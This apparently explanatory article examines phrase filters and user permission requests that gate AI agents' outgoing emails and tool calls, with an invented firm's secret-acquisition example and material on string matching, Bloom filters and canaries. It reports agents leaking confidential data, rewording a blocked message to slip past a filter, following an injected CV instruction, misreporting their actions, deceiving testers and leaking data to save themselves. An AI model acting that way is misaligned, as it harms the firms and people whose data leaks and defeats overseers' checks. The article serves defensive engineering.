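# Phrase filters on AI agents' outputs and permission requests to users: what they catch and what they miss

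## Background: what leaves an agent, and the two checks on it

Phrase filters and permission requests are two checks on what an AI agent sends out. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a command line. A phrase filter blocks an output that contains a string from a fixed list, such as the code name of a secret project. A permission request asks the user to approve or refuse one specific action before the agent takes it. Both checks are older than language models. Companies have scanned outgoing mail for card numbers for decades, and phones ask before an app uses the camera. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent is running.

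### How a tool call becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To send an email, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives its arguments (the recipient, subject line and body). Ordinary software then carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's Claude models. The operator (whoever builds or runs the agent) lists the available tools and the form their inputs must take. When the model replies with a tool call, the operator's program extracts the arguments, performs the operation and returns the result. The model then either calls another tool or writes its final answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same arrangement for the models it hosts.

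A check that runs between the request and its execution is called a gate. It receives an output before release and can pass, change, hold or block it. After a block, the program usually reports the refusal to the model, which carries on working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automatic gate can replace most permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a refusal there goes back to the model as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path. The model can try again in a different form until it reaches three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, when Claude Code stops it and brings in the user.

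Some tool calls run before the operator's program can check them. Anthropic offers web search and page fetch tools that run on its own servers, and the operator typically sees a call to one of these tools only after it has finished. A gate in the operator's program would then be too late to stop a search query that contains a secret.

### What counts as egress

Egress is anything that leaves the agent's private context, which is the text the model works from: its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. The most visible kind is the reply on the user's screen. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* also includes messages to other agents, entries in the agent's stored memory and audit logs, and advises operators to run all of these outputs through the same filter. It recommends masking most kinds of sensitive data, so that the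 rest of the text stays useful, but blocking the whole output if it contains passwords or private keys.

The arguments of a tool call matter more than the reply, because the reply may contain no trace of the leak. An agent can put a password in an email and then tell the user, "I've sent the welcome email." The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea therefore examined what went into the email tool when they tested agents for leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice and also reports that some agents' accounts of their actions did not match what they had done.

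An agent's outputs also include files and images. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A phrase filter compares strings of characters, so it can't check the words in an image unless another program extracts them first.

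### An example: Norbridge and Calder

An invented example illustrates the two checks. A firm called Norbridge has an office agent that reads files, drafts documents and sends email for its staff. The agent has read in those files the details of a secret deal in which Norbridge will buy Calder, a pump maker in Leeds, for $40 million on 3 March. Inside the firm, the deal is called Project Heron.

Norbridge's phrase filter checks every reply and every tool call against four entries:

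- the code name "Project Heron"
- the phrase "acquire Calder"
- one canary, a unique made-up string that Norbridge has planted in the deal files, so that its appearance in an output proves a leak
- a pattern that fits the firm's access keys, the long strings of characters that let programs log in to its systems

Emails to outside addresses also need the user's approval. The filter runs first, so the user sees only the emails that pass it. Emails between colleagues go through only the filter.

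In a harmless case, a manager asks the agent to order desks, and the agent drafts an email to a furniture supplier: "Please deliver twelve desks on Thursday morning." The filter finds none of its four entries in the email. The address is outside the firm, so the program holds the email and shows the manager the recipient and the text. She spends a few seconds approving it, and the email goes out.

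The leaking email also starts from an ordinary request. The manager asks the agent to get a good price on renewing the firm's accounting software. To support the case for a discount, the agent writes to the vendor, "We will need sixty more seats, because Norbridge will acquire Calder on 3 March." The filter finds "acquire Calder" and blocks the email, so the manager is never asked to approve it. The agent then changes the reason to "because Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March". The email still reveals the whole secret, but it contains none of the four entries, so the filter passes it and the program asks the manager for approval. She may not read to the end of an email about software seats, and if she approves it, the vendor will learn about the acquisition.

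Real agents have come close to this. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a test, with no attacker, in which an agent was asked to negotiate a software renewal. The agent correctly gave the vendor current usage and competitors' prices, but it also disclosed the contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of seats.

### Misses and false alarms

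A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is a forbidden output that the gate passes, like the second draft to the software vendor. A false alarm is a permitted output that the gate stops, like the email the filter would block if Norbridge's finance director asked the agent to write to the firm's outside lawyers about Project Heron.

The rates for the two errors have different denominators. For its own gate, Anthropic defines the miss rate (false-negative rate) as the share of dangerous actions that get through, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) as the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks. Suppose that over three months the Norbridge agent drafts 1,000 emails to outside addresses, of which 10 give away the deal. The filter stops 7 of those 10 and also stops 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 3 in 10, or 30%, and its false-alarm rate is 20 in 990, or about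 2%. When leaks are rare, most stops can be mistakes even at a low false-alarm rate, as 20 of the 27 are here.

Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, since a filter that blocks everything has no misses and one with an empty list has no false alarms. AWS warns that false alarms from overly broad masking can degrade the output until users work around the filter.

The same two terms apply to permission requests. Approving a leak is a miss, and refusing a harmless email is a false alarm. Unlike a filter, a request also takes up the user's attention, even when the user answers correctly. In the invented three months, the filter passes 973 emails, 3 of which are leaks, so the manager has to find about one leak in every 324 emails. How well people do at such a task is an empirical question, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code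 approve 97% of the requests they see, which is not encouraging.

### Three sources of bad output

Both checks apply to the output, regardless of its cause. The cause still matters because it affects how a leak is worded, where it goes and whether there is a second attempt.

In an **honest mistake**, the agent is doing what the user asked but misjudges what it may share, or with whom. Anthropic separates plain misunderstanding from overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. The two are much alike for a check on outputs, since nobody is trying to evade it. In one incident inside the company, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic gate blocked it.

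Mistakes of this kind are common in tests. Baek and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks, with no attacker present, and none of the agents completed all of them both correctly and safely. Some of the failures they looked for involve data that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password. Others involve information that is harmless in itself but goes to the wrong audience, which a list of phrases cannot express. *CI-Work* (2026), by Wenjie Fu and colleagues, which is the source of the software-renewal case, tested nine models on simulated office tasks and found violation rates from 15.80% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.87% (Grok-3). Both models date from early 2025. Newer models vary even more. UKP Lab, a German research group, compared agents that scored above 75% on task completion and measured leakage from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an agent's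 competence at a task is a poor guide to how much it leaks.

According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the data-security firm Cyberhaven asked agents built on five models to publish a report on six months of product performance, and gave them access to files that included confidential board papers. The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs, often after recognising it as confidential. Some of it was facts extracted from the files and worked into new text, which a phrase filter would catch only if the agent kept a listed phrase. In 69 of the 87 runs the agent never raised the material with the user, and in 54 cases it published before the user had answered anything. Cyberhaven sells products against this sort of leak, and it tested a single simulated company in which the user, when asked, told the agent to use its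 own judgment, so the 87% will not carry over to other workplaces. The difference between letting an agent decide whether to ask and requiring it to wait for approval does carry over. At Norbridge the program holds every outside email until the manager answers, so the agent cannot send one without asking her, though she could still overlook the sentence about Calder.

In **prompt injection**, an agent reads outside material, such as a web page or an attachment, and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. In older software, a database could similarly run a visitor's input as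 a command, and programmers fixed this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C argues that this fix won't work for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He thinks the flaw may never go away entirely and advises designers to limit the damage.

Injection attacks have become much harder, at least against some models. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automatic gate on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's own coding agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. Repeated tries help the attacker. In a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against Claude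 Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the model before it, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

In an injected leak, unlike a mistaken one, an outsider chooses what the agent sends and where. The attacker can ask for the Calder deal in a form that no phrase filter's list is likely to contain. But the email has to go to an address the attacker can read, and an attentive manager may notice if that address is unfamiliar.

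A model may itself pursue something its user did not want. When Anthropic introduced its automatic gate, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Later evidence makes that less certain. Anthropic rated misaligned behaviour in its Mythos 5 model, including deception, as low, which does not mean absent. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had deceived and had tried to plant malicious code, but a count of unauthorised actions doesn't show how many came from a model's own goals and how many from overeagerness. *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a demonstration by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent called Cass did this. That was one staged experiment, so it is little evidence of how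 often such behaviour occurs.

This source is probably the rarest of the three and the hardest for both checks to stop. Such a model already has the secret in its context and learns from each refusal what the filter stops. It also writes the email the manager reads before approving it, so it can choose wording that gets past both her and the filter.

Norbridge therefore needs to know which leaks each check stops: copied phrases, reworded sentences or emails to strangers. It also needs to know how many proper emails each check blocks, and how much attention it takes from a manager who has 973 requests to answer, only three of which matter.

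## How a forbidden-phrase filter works

A phrase filter blocks an output w if w contains any phrase p from its list L. Formally, it blocks w if w = upv for some p in L, where u and v are the text before and after p and may be empty. The filter ignores the recipient, the purpose of the message and the meaning of the surrounding words, so the test takes little compute and its results are easy to predict. It also means that a filter can apply the test perfectly and still let through a message that reveals the secret, as happened with the Norbridge agent's second draft.

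A forbidden-phrase filter intercepts the output, normalises it (rewrites it to one standard form), searches it for the listed phrases, decides what to do about any match, and logs the result. A fast and exact method for the search has existed since 1975, so most of the practical difficulty lies in the other four steps.

### Interception and normalisation

Interception means routing every output through the gate before release. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate that sends all of an agent's outgoing text through one hook, a point in the software where other code can inspect and change a message. Stages run there in a fixed order, and each can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel the message. Rewrites build on each other, delays add up, and a single cancel drops the message regardless of the other stages. Metere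 designed the gate to counter agents under an attacker's control that hide data in innocent-looking text, but a phrase filter also benefits from a single hook, because an operator with separate filters for email, chat and file uploads has to keep three phrase lists consistent, and any new tool goes unfiltered until someone adds a filter for it.

Normalisation runs first in Metere's order, so that every later stage inspects text in the same form. A phrase filter needs this because computers compare characters by their numeric codes, which differ between "P" and "p" and between a space and a line break. Without normalisation, the entry "Project Heron" would miss the code name in a heading in capitals or wherever a line ended between the two words, even if nobody was trying to hide it. A normaliser typically puts all letters into lower case, reduces any run of spaces and line breaks to one space,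 deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets. The program has to normalise the list in the same way, since an entry with a capital "P" can't match text that has no capitals.

The filter also needs to search the text that the recipient will read, which can differ from what the model wrote. In a tool call, the body of an email is inside a structured request, where a line break is often written as the two characters `\n`. The operator's program should therefore extract the arguments before normalising them.

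A filter can search a normalised copy and send the original, or it can send the normalised text. Metere's gate sends the normalised text, so anything hidden in invisible characters disappears even if no stage recognises it. In Metere's own tests, with 20 trials for each kind of hidden message, a receiver could recover nothing from the five kinds that normalisation is meant to remove. Changes that a reader would notice, such as putting a whole email in lower case, should be made only to a copy used for searching.

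Each normalisation step makes some different texts identical, so adding steps can make the filter block harmless text. Suppose Norbridge listed the single word "Heron" and its normaliser deleted all spaces, to catch the code name when it contains a misplaced space. The harmless phrase "the other one" would become "theotherone", which contains "heron", and the filter would block it.

### Substrings, whole words and patterns

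The test defined above is substring matching, which finds the phrase anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. Norbridge's entry "acquire Calder" would therefore match "we hope to acquire Calderdale Council as a customer". Whole-word matching avoids this by requiring a word boundary, such as a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text, on both sides of the phrase. But it also misses "Herons" when the entry is "Heron".

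TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a filter that ignores case and matches only whole words unless the operator changes the settings. *Denied words*, a help page for the Ingenious chatbot platform, describes fixed rules that ignore case and punctuation and never return a partial match, so an entry for "crypto" matches "crYpto." but not "encrypt". Whole-word matching is a sensible default for ordinary vocabulary. Substring matching is better for a canary, because a canary is a made-up string that doesn't occur inside ordinary words.

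Some secrets have a known format but no fixed wording. An operator can describe the format with a regular expression, a short pattern that matches a whole set of strings. If Norbridge's access keys all consist of "NB-" and 20 letters or digits, one expression covers every key the firm will ever issue. An expression can also cover several forms of a word, such as "acquire", "acquires" and "acquired". But regular expressions introduce a new source of false alarms, because harmless strings can have the same format. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, whose digits are grouped like those of a US social security number.

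### Searching for every phrase in one pass

A filter can search for all its phrases in a single scan of the text, using a method from Aho and Corasick (1975), *Efficient String Matching*. Searching for each phrase separately would take 10,000 scans of every email if the list had 10,000 phrases. Aho and Corasick used their method to speed up a program that searched a library's citation index, cutting its running time to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been.

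The method first turns the list of forbidden phrases into a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state stands for the beginning of a listed phrase, except the start state, which stands for no progress. The machine reads the text one character at a time and never goes back. If the next character continues the phrase, the machine moves one state forward. If not, it follows a precomputed failure link to the state for the longest ending of the matched text that also begins a listed phrase, and tries the same character from there.

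Norbridge's list shows why the failure links matter. Suppose the firm's canary is "Caldrix-88", a fictitious product planted in the deal files as one of the things Norbridge will acquire. After normalisation the plain phrases are "project heron" (13 characters), "acquire calder" (14) and "caldrix-88" (10). No two begin with the same letter, so the machine needs one state for each character plus a start state, 38 in all. The table shows the machine's path through three possible endings of the email to the software vendor.

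| Text read so far | Part of a listed phrase matched so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| … norbridge will acquire cald | acquire cald | keep reading |
| … norbridge will acquire calder | acquire calder | match |
| … norbridge will acquire caldr | caldr | keep reading |
| … norbridge will acquire caldrix-88 | caldrix-88 | match (canary) |
| … norbridge is buying cald | cald | keep reading |
| … norbridge is buying calder | none | no match |

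After matching "acquire cald", the machine can continue towards "acquire calder" only if the next character is "e". If an "r" arrives instead, that phrase is no longer possible, but the last four characters, "cald", could be the start of the canary. The machine follows the failure link to "cald" on the canary's path, and the "r" takes it to "caldr". A program that started again at the "r" would miss the canary. In the reworded email, the machine follows the canary's path as far as "cald", but the path has no continuation for the "e", so the machine returns to the start.

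Aho and Corasick proved that the machine makes fewer than 2n moves on a text of n characters, however many phrases are on the list. An email of 2,000 characters takes fewer than 4,000 moves, whether Norbridge lists three phrases or 10,000. They also proved that the machine finds every listed phrase in the text and nothing else, so a phrase list is one of the few rules about text that software can enforce exactly. The filter's errors come from the list and the normalisation.

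The machine accepts only a finite list of fixed strings, so the pattern for access keys needs a separate regular-expression search. Some regular-expression programs become extremely slow on certain combinations of pattern and text, so the operator should set a time limit and decide in advance what happens when a search exceeds it.

### Hashed lists and Bloom filters

A list of forbidden phrases is itself sensitive. Anyone at Norbridge who can open the filter's settings can learn from the list that the firm will acquire Calder. Storing hashes instead of the phrases reduces this risk. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always produces the same number, and with a good hash function it is hard to recover the text from the number. The filter hashes each candidate phrase in the output and checks whether the result is in its list.

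Hashing rules out partial matches, because changing one character gives an entirely different number. The program therefore has to cut the output into candidates before hashing it, normally every word, every pair of neighbouring words and so on up to the length of the longest entry. In effect this is whole-word matching, and it depends heavily on normalisation. Hashing also provides only limited secrecy, because someone who holds the hashed list can hash guesses and compare them. A researcher recovered much of the hashed word list in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, this way. Guessing would soon reveal a code name made of two dictionary words, but not a long random canary.

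A Bloom filter stores the list more compactly and never misses a listed phrase, but it sometimes flags a phrase that isn't listed. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes it as a row of m bits, all initially 0, with k different hash functions that each map a phrase to one bit. To add a phrase, the program sets the bits chosen by the hash functions to 1. To check a candidate phrase, it applies the same functions and looks at the bits they choose. If any of them is 0, the candidate is certainly not on the list. If all of them are 1, the candidate is probably on the list, although other phrases may together have set those bits.

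The rate of these false reports follows from a short calculation. Adding n phrases means choosing a bit kn times. Each choice leaves a given bit alone with probability 1 − 1/m, so the bit is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). An unlisted candidate causes a false report only if all k of its bits are 1, and the probability of that is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

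More hash functions give a candidate more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the row with 1s faster. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that the best compromise is k = (m/n) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 0. For a list of 10,000 phrases with 10 bits each, m is 100,000, so the row takes up 12.5 kilobytes. The best k is 6.9, which rounds to 7. Then kn/m is 0.7, and the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.503^7, or about 0.8%.

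The 0.8% rate of false reports applies to each candidate, not to each email. A 300-word email contains 897 candidates of one, two or three words, so about seven will cause a false report, and hardly any email of that length would get through without one. A Bloom filter is therefore useful here only as a quick first check, with an exact list to confirm the few candidates it reports. Alternatively, the filter could use more memory. With 30 bits a phrase and 21 hash functions, only about one such email in 2,000 would cause a false report.

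Deleting phrases from a Bloom filter is also difficult. When the Calder deal becomes public, Norbridge will want to take its phrases off the list, but setting their bits back to 0 could also remove other phrases that share those bits. A variant that replaces each bit with a small counter solves this but takes about four times the space. Norbridge's list is too small to justify a Bloom filter. Even with 10,000 phrases of 15 characters, an Aho–Corasick machine has at most about 150,000 states, which a modern server can handle easily. Bloom filters make sense for much larger lists, such as the account numbers of several million customers.

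### The word filter in Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is the AWS service through which companies run language models, and its optional safety checks include a word filter. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a ready-made list of profanities, which AWS updates, and a custom list of up to 10,000 entries. Each custom entry can have at most three words and, according to AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig*, at most 100 characters. The operator can turn the filter on separately for users' messages to the model and for its responses.

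AWS describes the matching rule only as "exact match", which leaves open whether case matters and whether an entry matches inside a longer word. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, an unofficial study guide, describes the matching as whole-word and case-insensitive, so an entry for "competitor" would not catch "competitors". This is plausible, but a firm that relies on the filter should test a dozen variants of its own entries before trusting either account.

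Three of Norbridge's four entries would fit in Bedrock's word filter, which accepts only fixed words and phrases. The fourth, the pattern for access keys, would have to go in Bedrock's separate filter for sensitive information, which accepts regular expressions. The word filter's three-word limit suits names and slogans, but a firm can't list a whole sentence from a confidential memo. It would have to choose a three-word fragment distinctive enough not to appear in other people's emails.

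### Text that arrives in pieces

Language models produce text a little at a time, and many products display it as it comes, which is called streaming. If "acquire Calder" is a listed phrase, the user may already have read "acquire Cal" by the time "der" arrives. The filter therefore has to hold back any text that might be the start of a listed phrase.

The Aho–Corasick machine determines exactly how much text to hold. At every point, its state represents the longest ending of the text so far that could begin a listed phrase. The program holds that ending and releases everything before it. After "Norbridge will acquire cal", it holds the 11 characters of "acquire cal". If the next letter is another "l", as in "acquire callers", the held text can no longer begin a listed phrase, so the program releases everything. It needs to hold at most one character less than the longest phrase, because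 a complete phrase is already a match. For Norbridge's plain phrases, that is 13 characters, which a reader would not notice. Whole-word matching adds one character because the filter has to check whether the word continues. The 23-character key pattern would raise the maximum to 22, but a regular expression that allows matches of any length has no maximum.

Commercial filters tend to work in larger blocks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock collects one or more blocks of text and checks them before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each block immediately and checks it in the background, so a match stops only later blocks. The user then sees the reply break off mid-sentence, as ChatGPT's replies did in 2024 at certain people's names. Asynchronous checking may be acceptable for profanity,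 where the harm grows with the amount of text, but it is nearly useless for protecting a secret, because Bedrock has already sent the phrase by the time the filter reacts.

The size of the blocks also affects what a filter catches. For agents built on Bedrock, the default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is a check every 50 characters, and an example with a much shorter interval splits the word "Agent" between two blocks. If a filter examined each 50-character block by itself, a boundary would split a 14-character phrase about 26% of the time, and the filter would miss it. An operator can test whether this happens by placing a listed phrase across a boundary. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a gateway that passes model output to the AWS filter, small blocks allow a faster reaction but need more calls to the filter, while large blocks delay the reaction.

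Streaming is a problem for replies on a screen, but not for an email that an agent sends through a tool. The software can't carry out a tool call until the request is complete, so the filter can check the whole text without adding delay.

### What the filter does after a match

After a match, an operator has four main options.

| Action | What goes out | Cost if the match was a false alarm | Remaining risk |
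|---|---|---|---|
| Block | nothing | the whole message is lost | the agent tries again in other words |
| Redact | the message without the phrase | a damaged message | the rest of the text gives the secret away |
| Regenerate | a new draft | a short delay | the new draft has the same content |
| Ask the user | whatever the user approves | the user's time | the user approves a leak |

Redaction works well when the string is itself the secret. An access key is useless to the recipient once its characters are removed. Redaction would protect the Calder deal less well. TrueFoundry's filter would by default replace the phrase with "FILTERED", but the vendor would still read that Norbridge needs sixty more seats because of something confidential it will do on 3 March. A curious sales manager could infer a lot from that. Bedrock's word filter can't redact. On a match, it either replaces the output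 with a message the operator has written or only reports the match.

Regeneration is probably the most helpful option for an accidental profanity, but it can let secrets through. The program keeps asking for drafts until one passes, and the filter can't distinguish a draft that leaves out the secret from one that rewords it. Metere's gate has an optional stage in which another model rewrites every outgoing message to destroy codes hidden in the choice of words. This doesn't help at Norbridge, because the stage is designed to preserve the message's meaning, which is what has to stay secret.

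An operator can also start with a filter that takes no action. Metere recommends that stages which might damage legitimate messages begin in an audit mode, where they only log what they would have done, until the operator has seen how often they would have been wrong. The drawback appeared in Metere's tests, where four kinds of hidden message went out with their contents intact under the default settings, although the gate flagged every one. Canaries don't need an audit, because nobody writes one by accident, but for a phrase list a week or two is usually worth that risk, since it shows which entries turn up in ordinary work.

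The log records what happened in either case. For each match, AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* lists the matched text and the action taken. AWS advises operators to record the destination too, and to set an alarm for a sudden rise in matches, which may mean that someone is manipulating the agent. Because a log of matches collects forbidden phrases in one place, Norbridge would do better to record "entry 2" than "acquire Calder", and to leave out the surrounding sentence.

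### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash, time out or lose its connection to the service that does the checking, so the operator has to choose what happens to unchecked outputs. A filter that fails closed blocks them, and the agent can't send anything until someone fixes the fault, while a filter that fails open lets them through, and the agent carries on without a filter. API7, which makes a gateway for model traffic, controls this choice with a setting named "fail_open", which is "false" in its example for Bedrock.

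A developer can easily build a filter that fails open, letting text through when something goes wrong, without noticing. Metere points out that agent software often ignores errors in add-on components so that one faulty plug-in can't stop all messages. If a filter signals "block" by raising an error, such software would ignore the error and send the text anyway. In Metere's design, a stage returns an explicit decision to cancel, and the gate also treats a crash in an enforcing stage as a cancel. The optional rewriting stage still fails open, so the text goes out without the rewrite when that stage's model is unavailable.

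Failing closed is the right choice for emails that leave the firm, because an hour's delay seldom matters and a leak is permanent. Also, if a filter fails open, anyone who can crash it can bypass it. Failing open may do less damage for harmless, urgent traffic, such as an agent's alerts to the staff who run its servers.

### Which outputs reach the filter

A filter affects only the text that passes through it. Metere's hook, for example, handles the text of a message, but structured elements such as buttons and forms need a separate checkpoint. An agent that works with other agents produces many more kinds of output, most of which never appear on the user's screen.

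*AgentLeak*, a test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, measures how much an operator misses by checking only the final reply. It consists of 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each task, the agents can access a store of private facts, typically 29, but need only about three for the job. Any other fact that appears in an output counts as a leak. The researchers ran the tasks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They built recording points for seven channels: the final reply, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, system logs, and stored files. They measured three of these channels in all 4,979 valid runs.

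| Channel (two agents) | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final reply | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

In 2,076 runs, the final reply was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. That is 41.7% of all runs, including those with no leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as 41.7% of violations. Checking only the final reply would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. Their motivating example is a scheduling agent that returned a faultless appointment confirmation after sending a patient's complete medical record to another agent.

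These numbers depend on a strict definition of a leak. A message between agents in the same system counts even if no outsider sees it, on the principle that each agent should receive only what it needs. A firm concerned only about outsiders would count far fewer leaks. The models are also old. A smaller measurement is closer to Norbridge's problem. In 100 tasks per model, the agents sent outside tools private facts that the job did not require in 62% to 86% of cases. In more than 65% of the tasks, private data reached a tool or a log but not the final reply, so a filter on replies would have missed it.

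In a comparison without attackers, a filter on the final reply cut leaks there from 48% of runs to 1%, but left the rate on messages and memory at 31%. When the researchers applied the same kind of redaction to messages and memory in 120 tasks, leaks on those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter redacted some facts that the second agent needed.

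That redaction had an advantage over Norbridge's filter because the researchers knew in advance every private fact and which ones each agent was allowed to have. Simpler matching did much worse in a separate comparison on 1,000 labelled pieces of text. A search for planted canaries found 8% of the leaks, with no false alarms, and adding patterns for items such as card numbers raised this to 18%. A longer list of phrases would have found more, but the models had put many of the remaining leaked facts into their own words.

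## What exact matching catches, and what it wrongly stops

Exact matching works when only the exact string can do harm. A login page accepts only the exact characters of a password, so a thief can't use a summary of one. Exact matching can miss a leak of the Calder deal, because "Norbridge is buying Calder" does the same damage as the phrase on the filter's list.

That condition protects against misses. The string must also not appear in harmless text, or the filter will raise false alarms. The table shows whether five items a firm might put on a list meet both conditions.

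| Item | Does a reworded version still do harm? | Does the string occur in harmless text? |
|---|---|---|
| Random password | no | almost never |
| Card number | no | sometimes, as some other long number |
| Canary | no, it has no value of its own | no, if its owner chose it well |
| Person's name | yes, a description can identify the person | yes, other people share it |
| Secret plan | yes | often, since its words are ordinary |

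A password of 16 random letters and digits passes both tests. But a person may choose an ordinary word as a password, and a filter that listed "sunflower" would stop every email about sunflowers. The filter also catches only passwords that were added to its list in advance.

A card number is easier, because a filter can recognise one it has never seen. The last digit is a check digit, which the card company calculates from the others. To test a number, a program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. For a valid number, the total is a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for testing, the eight undoubled 1s add up to 8, the seven doubled 1s to 14, and the doubled 4 to 8, which makes 30. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the program would reject the number. A random 16-digit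 number passes one time in ten, so if Norbridge sent 500 emails containing 16-digit order numbers, the check would reduce the false alarms from 500 to about 50.

An exact-match filter misses a password or card number if someone re-encodes it, because the characters change. The recipient can still recover the original if the encoding is reversible. An agent is unlikely to re-encode a string this way by mistake, but an attacker can ask it to.

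### Canaries

A canary passes both tests by design, but it isn't the secret. Norbridge wants to protect the deal, and "Caldrix-88" reveals a leak only if the agent copies that string along with the deal information. An agent that attaches a whole page of the deal file will include the canary, but one that sums up the deal in a sentence almost certainly won't. This is probably the main reason the search for canaries in *AgentLeak* found so few of the leaks.

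Canaries work better when the secrets are themselves strings. Security staff have planted fake passwords, accounts and database records for more than twenty years, usually calling them honeytokens. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea. A fake login can also raise an alarm after it has left the firm, when the thief tries to use it. Norbridge's filter already has a pattern for access keys, so canaries would help it more with passwords, which have no common format.

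Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the chance that a canary exposes a thief. Suppose an agent can see m real passwords and k canaries, and an attacker gets it to send out one of these strings. If the attacker can't tell them apart, all m + k strings are equally likely to go, so the chance that the leaked one is a canary is k/(m + k). The detector misses a leaked canary with probability β and catches it with probability 1 − β. The chance of an alarm is therefore

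k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

In Chauhan and Revankar's small test, the detector caught 99% of single leaked canaries, so β is 0.01. If Norbridge's agent can see three real passwords and the firm plants nine fake ones, the chance of an alarm is 9/12 × 0.99, or about 74%. With one canary it would be 25%, and reaching 95% would take 72. The chance can never exceed 99%, because extra canaries only make the thief more likely to take one, and the detector would still miss 1% of those thefts.

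A thief who takes more strings is easier to catch. Suppose Norbridge plants only three canaries beside its three passwords. A thief who takes one string at random has a 50% chance of avoiding the canaries. If the thief takes two, the chance that both are real passwords is 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%.

The formula assumes that the attacker chooses at random. Chauhan and Revankar point out that the factor k/(m + k) can drop sharply if something in the agent's context shows which password really works. If a note in the file reads "use this one for the supplier's site", the attacker will ask for that one, and adding more canaries won't help. The assumption also fails for honest mistakes, because an agent that emails a login to a helpful supplier will normally send the one that works. In a wider comparison by the same researchers, searching for canaries alone detected only 30% of attacks but raised no false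 alarms.

A thief who recognises only some of the canaries does less damage to the scheme. Weinberg generated 32 fake credentials from ordinary templates and 32 tailored to invented companies, with plausible server and project names. Simulated scanners flagged an average of 39% of the template versions and 13% of the tailored ones. If a thief discarded 39% of Norbridge's nine canaries and none of its real passwords, the chance of an alarm would fall from 74% to about 64%. These rates are only a rough guide, since Weinberg designed the tailored credentials to avoid the same checks the scanners used. Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose to 100%, but this score was computed without anyone looking at the credentials.

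A canary also has to be unlike ordinary language. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of how false web pages affect chatbots' recommendations, checked the chatbots' answers for invented Chinese brand names by searching for each name's first two characters. The checks reported a brand name 0.30% of the time even when the chatbots had received no page about the brands. One of the two-character strings also means "and cloud", so it can appear in any text about cloud computing. A canary made of twenty random letters and digits would avoid this problem.

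### Pattern rules on imperfect text

Text often changes slightly before it reaches a filter, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) measured how much this affects their filter for assistants that watch a user's shared screen. The filter removes secrets before the model sees them, so it guards the assistant's input as well as its output, but the matching problem is the same. It uses normalisation and fixed patterns, without a language model.

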